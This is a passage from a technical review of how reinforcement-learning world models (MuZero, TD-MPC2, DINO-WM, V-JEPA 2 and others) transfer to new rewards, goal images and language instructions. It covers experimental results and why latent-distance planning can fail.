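| DreamerV3, world model unfrozen | Relabelled experience | 1 of 5 |
| Symbolic variant, no labels | Relabelled experience | 4 of 5 |
| Symbolic variant, labels at some places | Formula | 4 of 5 |
| Symbolic variant, labels throughout | Formula | 5 of 5 |

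The variants with labels throughout adapted almost immediately, but they had a large advantage because the labels used in training covered exactly the properties that later rewards would depend on. Even the partly labelled variants had labels at the centre of every room, including the one that would become the new goal.

In MiniGrid-Large and Sokoban, DreamerV3 was unstable and had not converged on the training task, so there is little reason to expect it to solve a new one. The clearest failures of transfer are in the two MiniWorld environments, where DreamerV3 had learned the old task but neither version adapted to the new one. In MiniGrid-Small, unfreezing the model helped, which suggests that the frozen latent state was poorly suited to predicting the new reward.

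But poor training performance can't fully explain the results. The unlabelled symbolic variants also failed to learn the training task in MiniGrid-Large and Sokoban, yet they adapted in four of the five environments, which means they must have adapted in at least one of those two. These variants had no extra labels and used the same relabelling procedure as DreamerV3, so the structure of the reward predictor seems to have helped by itself. However, each agent had collected its own experience, and differences in the data could also have contributed.

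Tamassia and colleagues also tested the labelled variants without training a new policy. They inserted the new goal into the formula and planned with a tree search of 256 expansions per step. Across 15 challenges of varying difficulty, the models with labels throughout succeeded in 75.6% of episodes and the partly labelled ones in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures came from the limits of the search. In MiniWorld-Large, for example, neither kind of model ever reached the most distant goal.

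This result is encouraging for retargeting. The models learned their dynamics while the agent pursued a single goal, yet for a goal on the other side of the map, planning with them was nearly as successful as planning with the real dynamics. They also had a decoder and position labels, which MuZero's model lacks, to keep the relevant information in the latent state.

### Separating the training objective from the data

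None of these experiments establishes how much a reward-based training objective harms transfer. Measuring that would require training several models with the same network and data, varying only the loss, and then testing them on a different reward. The cheetah experiment with Plan2Explore varied both the data and the objective, as do most later comparisons. Few studies come close to separating the effects of the two, and those that do use very small models.

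*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports experiments with large DreamerV2 networks in which either the image loss or the reward loss could no longer shape the latent state. Removing the influence of images lowered scores on 51 of 55 games. Removing that of rewards lowered scores on 22, raised them on 15 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that latent states less specific to past rewards may generalize better to unseen situations. This remains a conjecture, because each agent collected its own data and played the game it had trained on.

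Keller and colleagues did test their three model designs on new rewards, though none of the designs was decision-focused. But the designs also differed in their auxiliary predictors and loss weights, and Keller and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as an isolated test of the loss.

*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest comparison of objectives. It uses the same simulator and the same kind of model to compare maximum likelihood with a decision-focused objective, which maximizes the real return of the policy planned in the model. In one environment, an agent moves 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 units per step in another, but the model can represent only one step length.

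The training reward depended only on the first direction, so the decision-focused model learned a step length close to 1.5. The new rewards also depended partly on the second direction, where going beyond 13 units brought a large penalty. After three steps in that direction, the decision-focused model predicts a position of about 4.5, but the agent is at 15 and has incurred the penalty. The maximum-likelihood model learned the average of the two directions' step lengths, 3.25, which is wrong for both. As the new rewards differed more from the training reward, the decision-focused model's performance fell sharply, while the maximum-likelihood model tended to transfer better.

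Sharma and colleagues fitted linear models to nonlinear tumour growth in a simulator of cancer treatment. The maximum-likelihood model produced poor policies, even though its typical error in predicting the drug's concentration was 0.14, compared with 3.9 for the decision-focused model. A model optimized for a range of trade-offs between tumour size and side effects did best on new trade-offs. Several decision-focused models that did equally well on the training reward differed greatly on other rewards.

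Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, removed the effects of data and network training by examining all 21,147 ways to merge the states of nine-state environments into groups. For one task, they selected the groupings that allowed the highest reward and, separately, those that best predicted the rewards following arbitrary sequences of actions. When they tested both sets on other tasks, the groupings selected for prediction yielded more reward on average.

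This isn't a comparison with a reward-free model, because both selection criteria use reward and the dynamics could also change between tasks. It does show that transfer depends heavily on what the model has to predict. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a three-by-three grid earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. A model that only has to support the best policy can merge all nine squares into one, because the agent should always move right. A model that has to predict rewards for any sequence of moves must keep track of the column, which is enough if the reward later moves to another column. Neither model needs to represent the row, so neither would work for a reward for reaching the top of the grid.

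## Models trained on many tasks and tested on new ones

A decision-focused model can ignore less of the environment when it has to support more varied tasks. With enough varied tasks, it might become nearly as reusable as a reward-free model, without using capacity on details that no task needs. Grimm and colleagues' theory doesn't determine how many tasks a neural network would need, but researchers have tried between 10 and 200.

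### MuZero on 10 or 45 robot tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on either 10 or 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on the benchmark's held-out tasks. The agent learned from 50 million frames of camera images in total. The baseline was a Q-learning agent with the same network architecture and replay method but no planning. Another version of MuZero was also trained to reconstruct images, which favored latent states that kept details the rewards didn't require.

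| Agent | Training tasks | Success on training tasks | Zero-shot success on new tasks | Success on new tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 10 | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| Q-learning | 45 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 45 | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

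MuZero's zero-shot success was lower with 45 training tasks than with 10, but this doesn't show that training on more tasks reduced transfer. The total was 50 million frames in both cases, so each of the 45 tasks got fewer frames, and the agent learned them less well. The two benchmarks also use different test tasks. Reconstruction made almost no difference to zero-shot success. Each of these figures comes from only two or three runs.

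During fine-tuning, the agents trained for another 10 million frames on the new tasks, and the dynamics network kept learning. Both pretrained agents accumulated fewer failures than agents trained from scratch, which Anand and colleagues call weak positive transfer. MuZero had fewer failures than Q-learning, but with 45 training tasks the difference was small and Q-learning ended slightly ahead. Q-learning therefore got much of the benefit of pretraining without ever planning with a model.

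### When nobody tells the agent the reward

The zero-shot scores probably understate what MuZero's model had learned about the arm. The agent received no description of the new task and could only try to infer it while acting, from its last 15 images and its past rewards. An image of an object beside the gripper doesn't show whether to push the object or pick it up. Plan2Explore, by contrast, received the new reward function. MuZero also planned with reward, value and policy predictions learned from the old tasks, so it could have pursued the wrong goal even with a perfect dynamics model.

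Meta-World's test tasks also introduced new objects, which made the test even harder. An agent trained on drawers, for example, may not have learned how a lock turns. The tasks therefore don't fit Anand and colleagues' definition of task generalization, in which the reward changes but the dynamics stay the same. In an easier test, only the goal's position changed within a familiar task (reaching, pushing, or picking and placing). MuZero succeeded in every episode, and Q-learning in at least 97.5% of them.

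Anand and colleagues suggested several reasons for the weak transfer, including that the training data favoured the training tasks and left the model inaccurate elsewhere. They proposed more exploratory pretraining as a remedy. When Walker and colleagues later tried this on Meta-World, the gain was small and temporary, so narrow data are probably not the whole explanation.

They also suspect that training on task rewards made the model over-represent what those tasks needed, so value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks. If missing information were the only problem, reconstruction should have helped more than it did. But reconstruction leaves the old reward, value and policy predictions in place, and these could have misdirected the search no matter how much information the latent state contained.

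Their other two explanations are that an agent that knows the dynamics must still discover the reward during fine-tuning, and that 15 frames is a short memory for working it out. Results from meta-learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, support these explanations. MAML, a meta-learning method, succeeded on 40.7% of its 45 training tasks and 39.9% of the new ones after a little practice. It did much worse than MuZero on the training tasks, but its success rate barely fell on the new ones. The comparison is loose because MAML trained for about 400 million steps on numerical measurements instead of images, and it was allowed to practise before the test.

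### New levels with the same rewards

The extra training losses were much more useful when the rewards stayed the same. Procgen is a collection of 16 Atari-like games in which a program generates the levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then tested them on unseen levels. The mazes, terrain and backgrounds changed, but the agent still had to collect or avoid the same kinds of things.

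On the new levels, MuZero scored 0.50 on average and Q-learning scored 0.36, where 1 is a reference maximum for each game. Adding a five-step model to the Q-learning agent raised its score to 0.45 even though the agent didn't plan with the model, so learning to predict was enough to improve the representation.

Reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to distinguish features of the true future from those of unrelated moments, raised it to 0.63. A loss for predicting the agent's own future latent states raised it to 0.64. On Meta-World, after training on 10 tasks, the same two losses lowered zero-shot success from 26.5% to about 17%. They also made the agent worse at its training tasks, so poorer transfer does not explain the whole drop.

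Anand and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to redraw the game from plain MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder's training change those states. In the maze game Chaser, the latent state held the character's precise current position but lost it after five predicted steps. The character's position matters for playing the game, so losing it is not the kind of harmless omission that value equivalence permits. Rewards alone may be too weak a training signal to teach a model even the dynamics its own task requires.

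However, keeping the character's position in the latent state did not guarantee a better score. With the reconstruction loss, the decoder could draw the character in the right place several steps ahead, but the median score on new Chaser levels stayed at 0.24, compared with 0.89 for either of the other two losses.

The benefit of the extra losses also depended on the number of training levels. With 10 levels, MuZero scored 0.07 on new ones, and no extra loss raised this above 0.13. With 100 levels, MuZero scored 0.29 and the best version scored 0.47, although each of these figures comes from a single run. If the number of tasks matters in the same way as the number of levels, 45 tasks may be too few to show how much a better model could help.

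### TD-MPC2 and the task embedding

The control agent in *TD-MPC2* learned up to 80 tasks with a single model. Its training objective is partly decision-focused:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \left(\lVert z'_t - \operatorname{sg}(h(s'_t, e)) \rVert^2 + \operatorname{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \operatorname{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\right)\right]$$

The first term compares the predicted next latent state $z'_t$ with the one that the encoder $h$ produces from the real next observation $s'_t$. The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ treats the encoder's output as a fixed target, which helps prevent collapse. The other two terms are cross-entropy losses for the predicted reward $\hat r_t$ and long-run value $\hat q_t$, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight. Unlike MuZero's loss, this loss has a term that doesn't depend directly on reward, although all three terms shape the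 same latent state.

The vector $e$ is the task embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the task and that the agent learns along with its networks. With it, TD-MPC2 doesn't have to infer the task during training, which was a problem for Anand's agent. But every part of the model, including the latent dynamics, takes $e$ as input, so the model can represent the same walker's movements differently depending on whether the task is to walk or to run. A new task has no embedding, so someone has to choose one or let the agent learn it.

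The learned embeddings reflected the environment more than the goal. Tasks with the same body or objects usually had similar embeddings, even when one rewarded walking and the other running. This is encouraging for transfer because the model seems to have grouped tasks by their dynamics.

The 80-task agent learned from 545 million recorded transitions from all 50 Meta-World tasks and 30 Control Suite tasks, 11 of them newly designed. Its average score on those tasks rose from 16.0 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. These scores measure how well one model performs many tasks it was trained on, so they don't measure transfer to new tasks.

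*TD-MPC2* trained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 10 held-out tasks. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 20 episodes of a Control Suite task and 100 of a Meta-World task, it scored about twice as high as an agent of similar size trained from scratch. Fine-tuning updated the entire model, including its dynamics.

The researchers also helped the agent by hand-picking a similar training task for each new task and starting from its embedding. They tried no other starting points. Running with the walker started from walking, running forward with the cheetah from running backward, and locking a door from opening one. The Control Suite half of the test was close to a pure change of reward, because the agent had already trained with the same bodies and on data from related movements. The benefit varied between tasks, and it is unclear whether this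 was because some had no closely related training task or because the agent had learned the related task poorly.

TD-MPC2 acts by planning, but a multi-task model can also be used to train new policies. In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues pretrain such a model on recorded data and improve policies by following gradients through its predictions. They argue that a well-regularized model can make this easier than the true dynamics would, because its predictions change more smoothly, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most useful for training policies.

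### Newt: 200 tasks described in words

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, scaled TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks from 10 collections, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games. Their agent, Newt, replaces the learned task embedding with an instruction in ordinary language, which a frozen text encoder turns into a vector. A user can therefore describe a new task without choosing an old one to start from. The instructions worked as well as task numbers on the training tasks, and removing them lowered the average score from 0.438 to 0.371 out of 1. Scores fell most where the observations didn't reveal the task. On RoboDesk, for example, all tasks share the same desk, so without an instruction the agent can't tell which object to move.

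Newt first trained on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, then practised all 200 tasks together for 100 million steps. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 20 held-out tasks, some with new bodies. It scored 0.192 before any practice on them, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, without demonstrations, Newt averaged 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent trained from scratch.

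This is a large gain, but Newt's dynamics were not frozen, and it carried over its policy and value networks as well as its model. Finding out what the dynamics contributed would require resetting these parts one at a time, as Walker and colleagues did. The final score is also about twice Newt's average on its training tasks. Either the held-out tasks were easier or training on one task at a time helped a great deal, so the comparison with training from scratch is more informative than the score.

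Another experiment provides separate evidence that Newt's dynamics are good. On eight tasks, Hansen and colleagues had the agent plan up to 48 steps ahead and carry out the whole plan without new observations. In most tasks, it did nearly as well as when it could keep correcting itself, although it was trained to predict only three steps ahead. Errors built up in the walker task, and in one spacecraft task the agent failed to slow down after reaching its target. The reward did not change in this test, but a model that is accurate for 48 steps has clearly learned to predict more than the next few rewards.

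A small change in the wording of an instruction could greatly affect how often Newt succeeded on a new task. On six pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts when the instruction named the object correctly. When Hansen and colleagues instead called the object a cube, a word used in Newt's training, success rose to 21.0%. On unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks, the same substitution lowered success from 10.5% to zero.

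The objects and the network weights were the same with both instructions, so Newt must already have been able to push the objects some of the time. It failed with the correct word because it did not recognize the task. The instruction also feeds into the encoder and the dynamics, so an unfamiliar word may have distorted the predicted movements as well as the predicted reward. Newt was trained with only one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks, which is very little data for learning how words relate to goals.

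### A larger model that learns from video first

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) tested a very different model on an expanded version of the same benchmark. The model has 350 million parameters and learned from 200 tasks. It follows the design of Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, in which the model learns to predict video before it learns about rewards. The reward predictor and a policy that imitates the recorded actions both take a language instruction as input. To act, the agent plans 32 steps ahead, starting its search from the imitation policy's suggestions.

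The 10 held-out tasks were new designs, and half were arcade games. Hansen and Wang tested the model on them before fine-tuning, then again after fine-tuning it on 50 trajectories per task from various sources. In the table, "curiosity" means that the agent sought out situations in which the model's predicted images changed when decoded and encoded again, a sign that the model was unreliable there.

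| Source of the fine-tuning data | Score on 10 new tasks | Score on 10 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random actions only | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert agents | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 | 0.308 |

The zero-shot score was more than twice that of random actions. Accurate video prediction can't explain this, because on the new tasks the model's predictions were much worse than repeating the last frame. The errors came largely from the encoder and decoder. Given an unfamiliar maze, they could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data, and the dynamics network then predicted movement through the wrong maze. The imitation policy may have produced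 much of the zero-shot score.

Retraining only the dynamics network barely improved these predictions. Once Hansen and Wang also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder, the predictions beat the repeated frame with every data source in the table. Newt did not have this problem in its transfer tests because it received positions and speeds directly. A general-purpose image encoder trained on far more varied video reconstructed the new tasks well without fine-tuning, so at least this part of the failure doesn't seem inherent in world models.

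Better prediction didn't always lead to better control. Fine-tuning on random actions greatly improved the video predictions for the new tasks, but the score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. The imitation policy may have learned from the random actions too, which would have given the planner worse suggestions. Fine-tuning on curiosity data raised the score to 0.325. This is better evidence that the model itself improved, because curiosity data contain no expert behaviour to copy. However, each score comes from three episodes per task. Hansen and Wang also report no results for an agent trained from scratch on the same 50 trajectories, so the benefit of pretraining on 200 tasks remains unmeasured.

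One of the few large comparisons of training with and without reward on the same data started from the pretrained model. The dynamics network was trained for another 30,000 updates, either with or without the reward loss affecting it. Both versions predicted held-out recordings from the 200 training tasks almost equally well. Adding a reward loss to a model that has already learned to predict video therefore seems to do little damage, at least over a short period and while video prediction continues. The comparison didn't include planning for a new reward.

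## Goal images and language goals: planning without a reward function

Unlike Newt, a goal-reaching agent doesn't have to predict the reward of a new task. As in Zhu's formulation, it encodes an image of the desired result as $z_g$ and searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to $z_g$. Planners commonly minimize the squared distance at the end of the plan, $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$.

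The agent can do most of the planning in advance by training a policy that takes the goal as an input, or it can search for a new plan each time it acts.

### An explorer and an achiever

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy in advance. Its agent, LEXA, has one world model and two policies that learn in imagination. The explorer seeks latent disagreement, as Plan2Explore does. The achiever takes a goal image as an extra input and practises reaching images from the agent's own stored experience. Both policies also act in the real environment for equal numbers of episodes, so the achiever's attempts help correct the model along the routes to its goals. At test time, the achiever receives a new goal image and acts without planning or further training.

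During training, the achiever is rewarded for being close to the goal, and Mendonca and colleagues tried two ways to measure closeness. One was the cosine similarity between the current latent state and the goal's latent state. This works badly when the image contains objects. If the goal image shows a block in the right-hand bin, the achiever can match most of the image by moving the arm into the pictured pose, and it gets a high reward without touching the block.

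The other measure was temporal distance. A network $d$ looks at two moments $k$ steps apart in an imagined trajectory of at most $H$ steps and learns to predict the time between them:

$$d(\hat e_t, \hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H}$$

Here $\hat e$ is the model's prediction of the image features. An arm can reach almost any pose in a few steps, while moving a block takes many, so a misplaced block now adds more to the distance than a misplaced arm. Imagined trajectories are short, so the network also trains on pairs of images from different trajectories and learns to assign them the maximum distance.

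The test used 40 goal images in four simulated domains. Two domains required a walker or a four-legged robot to adopt a pose, one had a robot arm with two blocks and two bins, and one had a robot arm in a kitchen. The table gives success rates.

| Domain | LEXA, cosine | LEXA, temporal | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker poses | 73.1% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Four-legged poses | 56.1% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
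| Blocks and bins | 45.8% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| Kitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% | 0.2% |

The two measures averaged about 45% and 44% across the domains. Choosing the better one for each domain raises the average to 59%, but this requires knowing whether the tasks will involve objects. Most of the earlier methods ran on LEXA's world model, and two of them also used its explorer, so a better model can't explain all of LEXA's lead.

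Mendonca and colleagues also made goal images for seven Control Suite tasks from Plan2Explore's test. LEXA scored 957 at making the walker stand and 937 on the hard reacher task. Plan2Explore had the reward functions for these tasks but scored only 331 at standing and less than 70 on the reacher task. The differences were much smaller on the other five tasks. LEXA's standing score supports the suspicion that missing dynamics did not cause Plan2Explore's low one. However, LEXA's achiever had practised reaching poses in the environment, so its data suited these tasks better, and early stopping may have inflated its scores.

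### Planning with pretrained visual features

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does not use a policy. It encodes images with a frozen copy of DINOv2, an image model that other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of pictures. DINOv2 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A second network learns to predict the next grid from recent grids and actions, using trajectories recorded without rewards.

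DINO-WM chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, which refines random action sequences over several rounds. Dyna-MPC plans in a similar way, but DINO-WM ranks the sequences by their predicted distance from the goal. Running ten rounds of 100 sequences took 53 seconds on one graphics processor, which is slow for a robot.

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in six simulated environments. In Maze and Wall, the agent has to reach a goal position, and in Wall it must go through a door to get there. In Reach, a two-joint arm has to match a pose, and in Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block. In the last two, an arm arranges a rope or gathers about 100 particles into a square. These two are scored by Chamfer distance, which measures how far the final arrangement of points is from the goal, so lower is better. The models they compared against were trained on the same reward-free recordings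 and also planned at test time.

| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope (distance) | Particles (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |

TD-MPC2 failed completely, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the missing reward signal. The test was harsh because TD-MPC2 normally learns from rewards. DreamerV3 learned to reconstruct images, which was enough for navigation but not for pushing a block.

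DINO-WM's advantage came largely from its encoder. When Zhou and colleagues used encoders that summarize the whole image in a single vector instead of a grid of patches, success on Push-T fell to 44% or less. A single vector may record that there is a T-shaped block but not exactly where it is. Adding a reconstruction loss to DINO-WM's dynamics model also lowered success on Push-T, from 92% to 80%.

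The Push-T result also depended on the recordings. The agent succeeded in 8% of trials with 200 trajectories, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500. These trajectories were noisy replays of expert demonstrations, and every goal was reachable within 25 steps, so the planner rarely had to consider situations unlike those in the recordings. In Maze, Wall and Reach, random actions provided enough coverage.

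Three further tests changed the environment as well as the goal. After training with many positions of the wall and door, DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials with new positions, compared with 76% for DreamerV3. After training on four block shapes, it succeeded in 34% of trials with two new ones, and no other method exceeded 18%. With fewer than half the usual number of particles, its distance from the goal was 0.63. The drop on new shapes is probably due partly to the training data for that test, which came from random actions instead of expert replays.

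### Photographs for a real robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same method to real robots. The encoder learned from 22 million videos and images, then stayed frozen while a predictor with about 300 million parameters learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm, with the position of its gripper in each frame. The robot data included failed attempts and had no labels for tasks, rewards or success. The planner again used the cross-entropy method, this time to minimize the sum of absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the goal image.

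The researchers tested the model on Franka arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. It always moved the gripper to the pictured position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate recordings from the same dataset, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each figure averages ten trials in each lab, so small differences mean little. When the task was only to grasp the box, the model succeeded in just 25% of trials, even though it also has to grasp the box to move it.

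To pick up and place an object, the robot needed three goal photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. It worked toward each in turn for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps. A person had therefore already broken the task into stages. Without the intermediate photographs, the planner would have had to look much further ahead, which multiplies the possible action sequences and gives prediction errors more time to build up.

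The results also depended on the camera's position. The model has to infer from the image which way is "left" or "forward" for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one. In one reaching test, the lowest-cost action pointed the right way but covered only about half the true distance. Replanning after every action can correct such an error, and in all three reaching tests the gripper ended within 4 cm of its goal.

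### Scoring imagined futures against a sentence

It is awkward to photograph the result of a task that nobody has done yet. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, let the user write an instruction instead. They began with a video-language embedding model, a network that other researchers had trained to find the video matching a given text. It turns videos and sentences into vectors in one shared space. The world model predicts the features that this network's vision encoder would produce for the future video. The network's final stage, $B$, then converts the predicted features $\hat z(a)$ into a vector of length 1 and does the same for the instruction $\ell$ together with the current image $o$. The cost is the negative of their similarity:

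$$C(a) = -\left\langle B(\hat z(a)),\; B(\ell, o) \right\rangle$$

Both $B$ and the vision encoder stay frozen. The world model trains only on video and actions, with no language. It receives each candidate action sequence as a series of rendered pictures of the robot alone and predicts how everything else will respond.

The main test used a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction described a cube and a destination, and some required general knowledge, for example about animals or landmarks. The 288 test tasks had new pictures, descriptions and cube colours. Planning with the model solved 87% of them, compared with 92% of the training tasks. Li, Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot actions, on the same demonstrations. These models' average success rate fell from 90%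 on the training tasks to 22% on the new ones, where the best model reached 47%.

The difference is large, but the test mainly measured how well each system understood instructions. All the test tasks used the same 12 motions as the training tasks, and the planner chose among 12 recorded trajectories, so picking one at random would succeed about 8% of the time. The vision-language-action models had to produce the motions themselves, but they did this well and failed mainly by choosing the wrong cube or destination.

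Prediction was still essential. When Li, Feng and colleagues skipped it and scored the current image with the rendered robot poses directly, success was 9%, about chance. With features of the real future in place of the predictions, success was 93%, so prediction errors lowered success by only six points. The choice of embedding model mattered more than these errors. With a smaller version of the same network, success was 33% even with the real futures.

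They then trained a version on real robot recordings and additional simulated data. In a realistic simulator, a conventional grasp sampler and motion planner proposed 16 trajectories at a time without access to the instruction. The model chose among them and completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2's model chose from the same candidates using a goal image and completed 25. In every failure, it chose the wrong object or destination. On a real Franka arm, the language-based planner completed 55 of 60 separate picking and placing steps. TiPToP, a modular planner that relies on a large vision-language model, completed 52.

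The model was less precise when the cross-entropy method had to find a movement without ready-made candidates. When the task was to push a named cube, it moved the right cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved a wrong one.

### Why an accurate model can plan badly

Planning by latent distance works only if plans with a lower latent cost really end closer to the goal. Three studies from 2026 examined cases in which they don't. All three mainly used LeWorldModel, a small reward-free model that Maes and colleagues introduced the same year. It learns its encoder and dynamics together by predicting the next latent state, with a penalty that prevents collapse.

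Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, derived a condition under which latent distance ranks plans correctly. Let $c(a)$ be the real distance from the goal after plan $a$, and $\hat c(a)$ the distance in the model. Suppose that the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and that the predicted final latent state is off by at most $\epsilon$. Then

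$$\mu\, c(a) - \epsilon \;\le\; \hat c(a) \;\le\; L\, c(a) + \epsilon$$

If $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a plan that ends 1 cm from the goal has a latent cost between 0.5 and 2.5, and a plan that ends 1.5 cm away has a latent cost between 1 and 3.5. These ranges overlap, so the planner may choose the worse plan. It is certain to reject the second plan only if that plan ends more than 3 cm from the goal. Even with perfect prediction ($\epsilon = 0$), the ranges for 1 cm and 1.5 cm are 1 to 2 and 1.5 to 3, which still overlap.

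To measure how well a model ranks plans on Push-T, Wang and colleagues scored 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs, both in the model and in the simulator. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. After one pass through the training data, LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.28 and succeeded in 49.3% of episodes.

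Wang and colleagues address this by adding two small networks during training. One predicts which action led from one latent state to the next. The other predicts the recorded action from the current latent state and a later one that serves as the goal. The researchers discard both networks before testing, so the planner stays the same. Success rose to 92.7%, but linear probes could extract about the same information from the latent states as before, so the original model already had the necessary information but arranged it badly for measuring distance.

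Better ranking explains only part of this gain. Adding the second network to the first raised success from 64.0% to 92.7%, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41, so this rise must have another cause. The second network may have helped by teaching the encoder something about good behaviour, since the Push-T recordings came from experts. The remedy mattered less with longer training. After ten passes, the improved model reached 98.7% on Push-T, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel, and the gains on three other tasks ranged from 1.3 to 9 points. Each version had only one training run.

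The ranking deteriorated as the search went on. For LeWorldModel and the improved versions, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.54 for the first random plans, about 0.25 halfway through the search and close to zero among the final 30. Good plans are harder to rank because they differ less. The search also keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost out of thousands, which favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. The two extra networks did not improve the ranking of the final plans.

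Distance in latent space can be misleading. For example, two positions on opposite sides of a wall can look almost the same to the camera and lie close together in latent space, although the route through the door is long. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, addressed this problem in two ways. They trained the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as it does when planning. They also trained a network $R(z, z', h)$ to estimate whether the agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. If a recorded trajectory took 12 steps between two states, the pair counts as reachable for $h = 15$ but not for $h = 10$. The planner can then favour plans that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable in the remaining time.

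These changes raised success in the Wall environment from 52.8% to 83.6%, compared with a LeWorldModel that had continued training without them. In TwoRoom, another navigation task, success rose from 88.8% to 98.0%. It rose by 3 to 4 points on a reaching task and a cube task, but results on those tasks varied by more than that between test groups. On Push-T, it fell by 0.4 points.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested the two training changes separately, without the adjusted planning cost. In Wall, multi-step prediction alone raised success to 69.6% and the reachability network alone to 60.0%, so poor long-range prediction was a larger part of the problem there than poor distances. In TwoRoom, the reachability network helped more. The network's labels come from recorded trajectories, so if the recordings contain only a detour, it will underestimate what the agent can reach. LEXA's temporal distance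 also counted steps, but along the achiever's imagined trajectories, which improved as the achiever did.

In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how actions change the latent state. If pushing a cube left and pushing it right produce nearly the same change, the planner has little basis for choosing between them. They froze each trained model and fitted a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states. On a simulated cube task, models with lower recovery error tended to plan better, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary prediction loss.

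It matters whether those latent states come from real images or from the model's predictions. The dynamics network takes the action as an input, so it can store it in the predicted states in a form that never occurs in states encoded from real images. Chen and colleagues detect this by fitting the recovery network on each kind of transition and testing it on both. The four combinations form the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix (ATM).

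They then changed the training to make actions easier to recover from real transitions, and success on the cube task rose from 74% to 84%. When they instead did this for predicted transitions, the error in recovering actions fell by more than two thirds on predicted transitions but hardly changed on real ones, and success reached only 78%. On TwoRoom and Push-T, the second method matched or slightly outperformed the first, so the evidence for this distinction comes mainly from the cube task. The first method is essentially the same as Wang and colleagues' action-predicting network, which also improved planning on a cube task.

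Chen and colleagues' measure takes seconds to compute once the latent states are stored, while testing a planner in a simulator can take hours. When two models' success rates on the cube task differed by more than 5 points, a score based on the measure ranked the better model higher 98.8% of the time. But the score needs calibration. With the weighting fitted to LeWorldModel variants, it ranked only 68.5% of pairs correctly when one of the two models was a DINO-WM.

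### Tasks that a goal cannot describe

Even a perfect latent distance couldn't express many rewards. The cost at the start of this section depends only on the final state $\hat z_T$, so two plans that end in the same state have the same cost, even if one carries a full cup over a laptop. A reward function can penalize the laptop route because it scores every step. It can also reward speed, which a still goal image doesn't show. The seven Control Suite tasks on which Mendonca and colleagues compared LEXA with Plan2Explore involve standing, balancing, reaching and similar goals, and none involves running.

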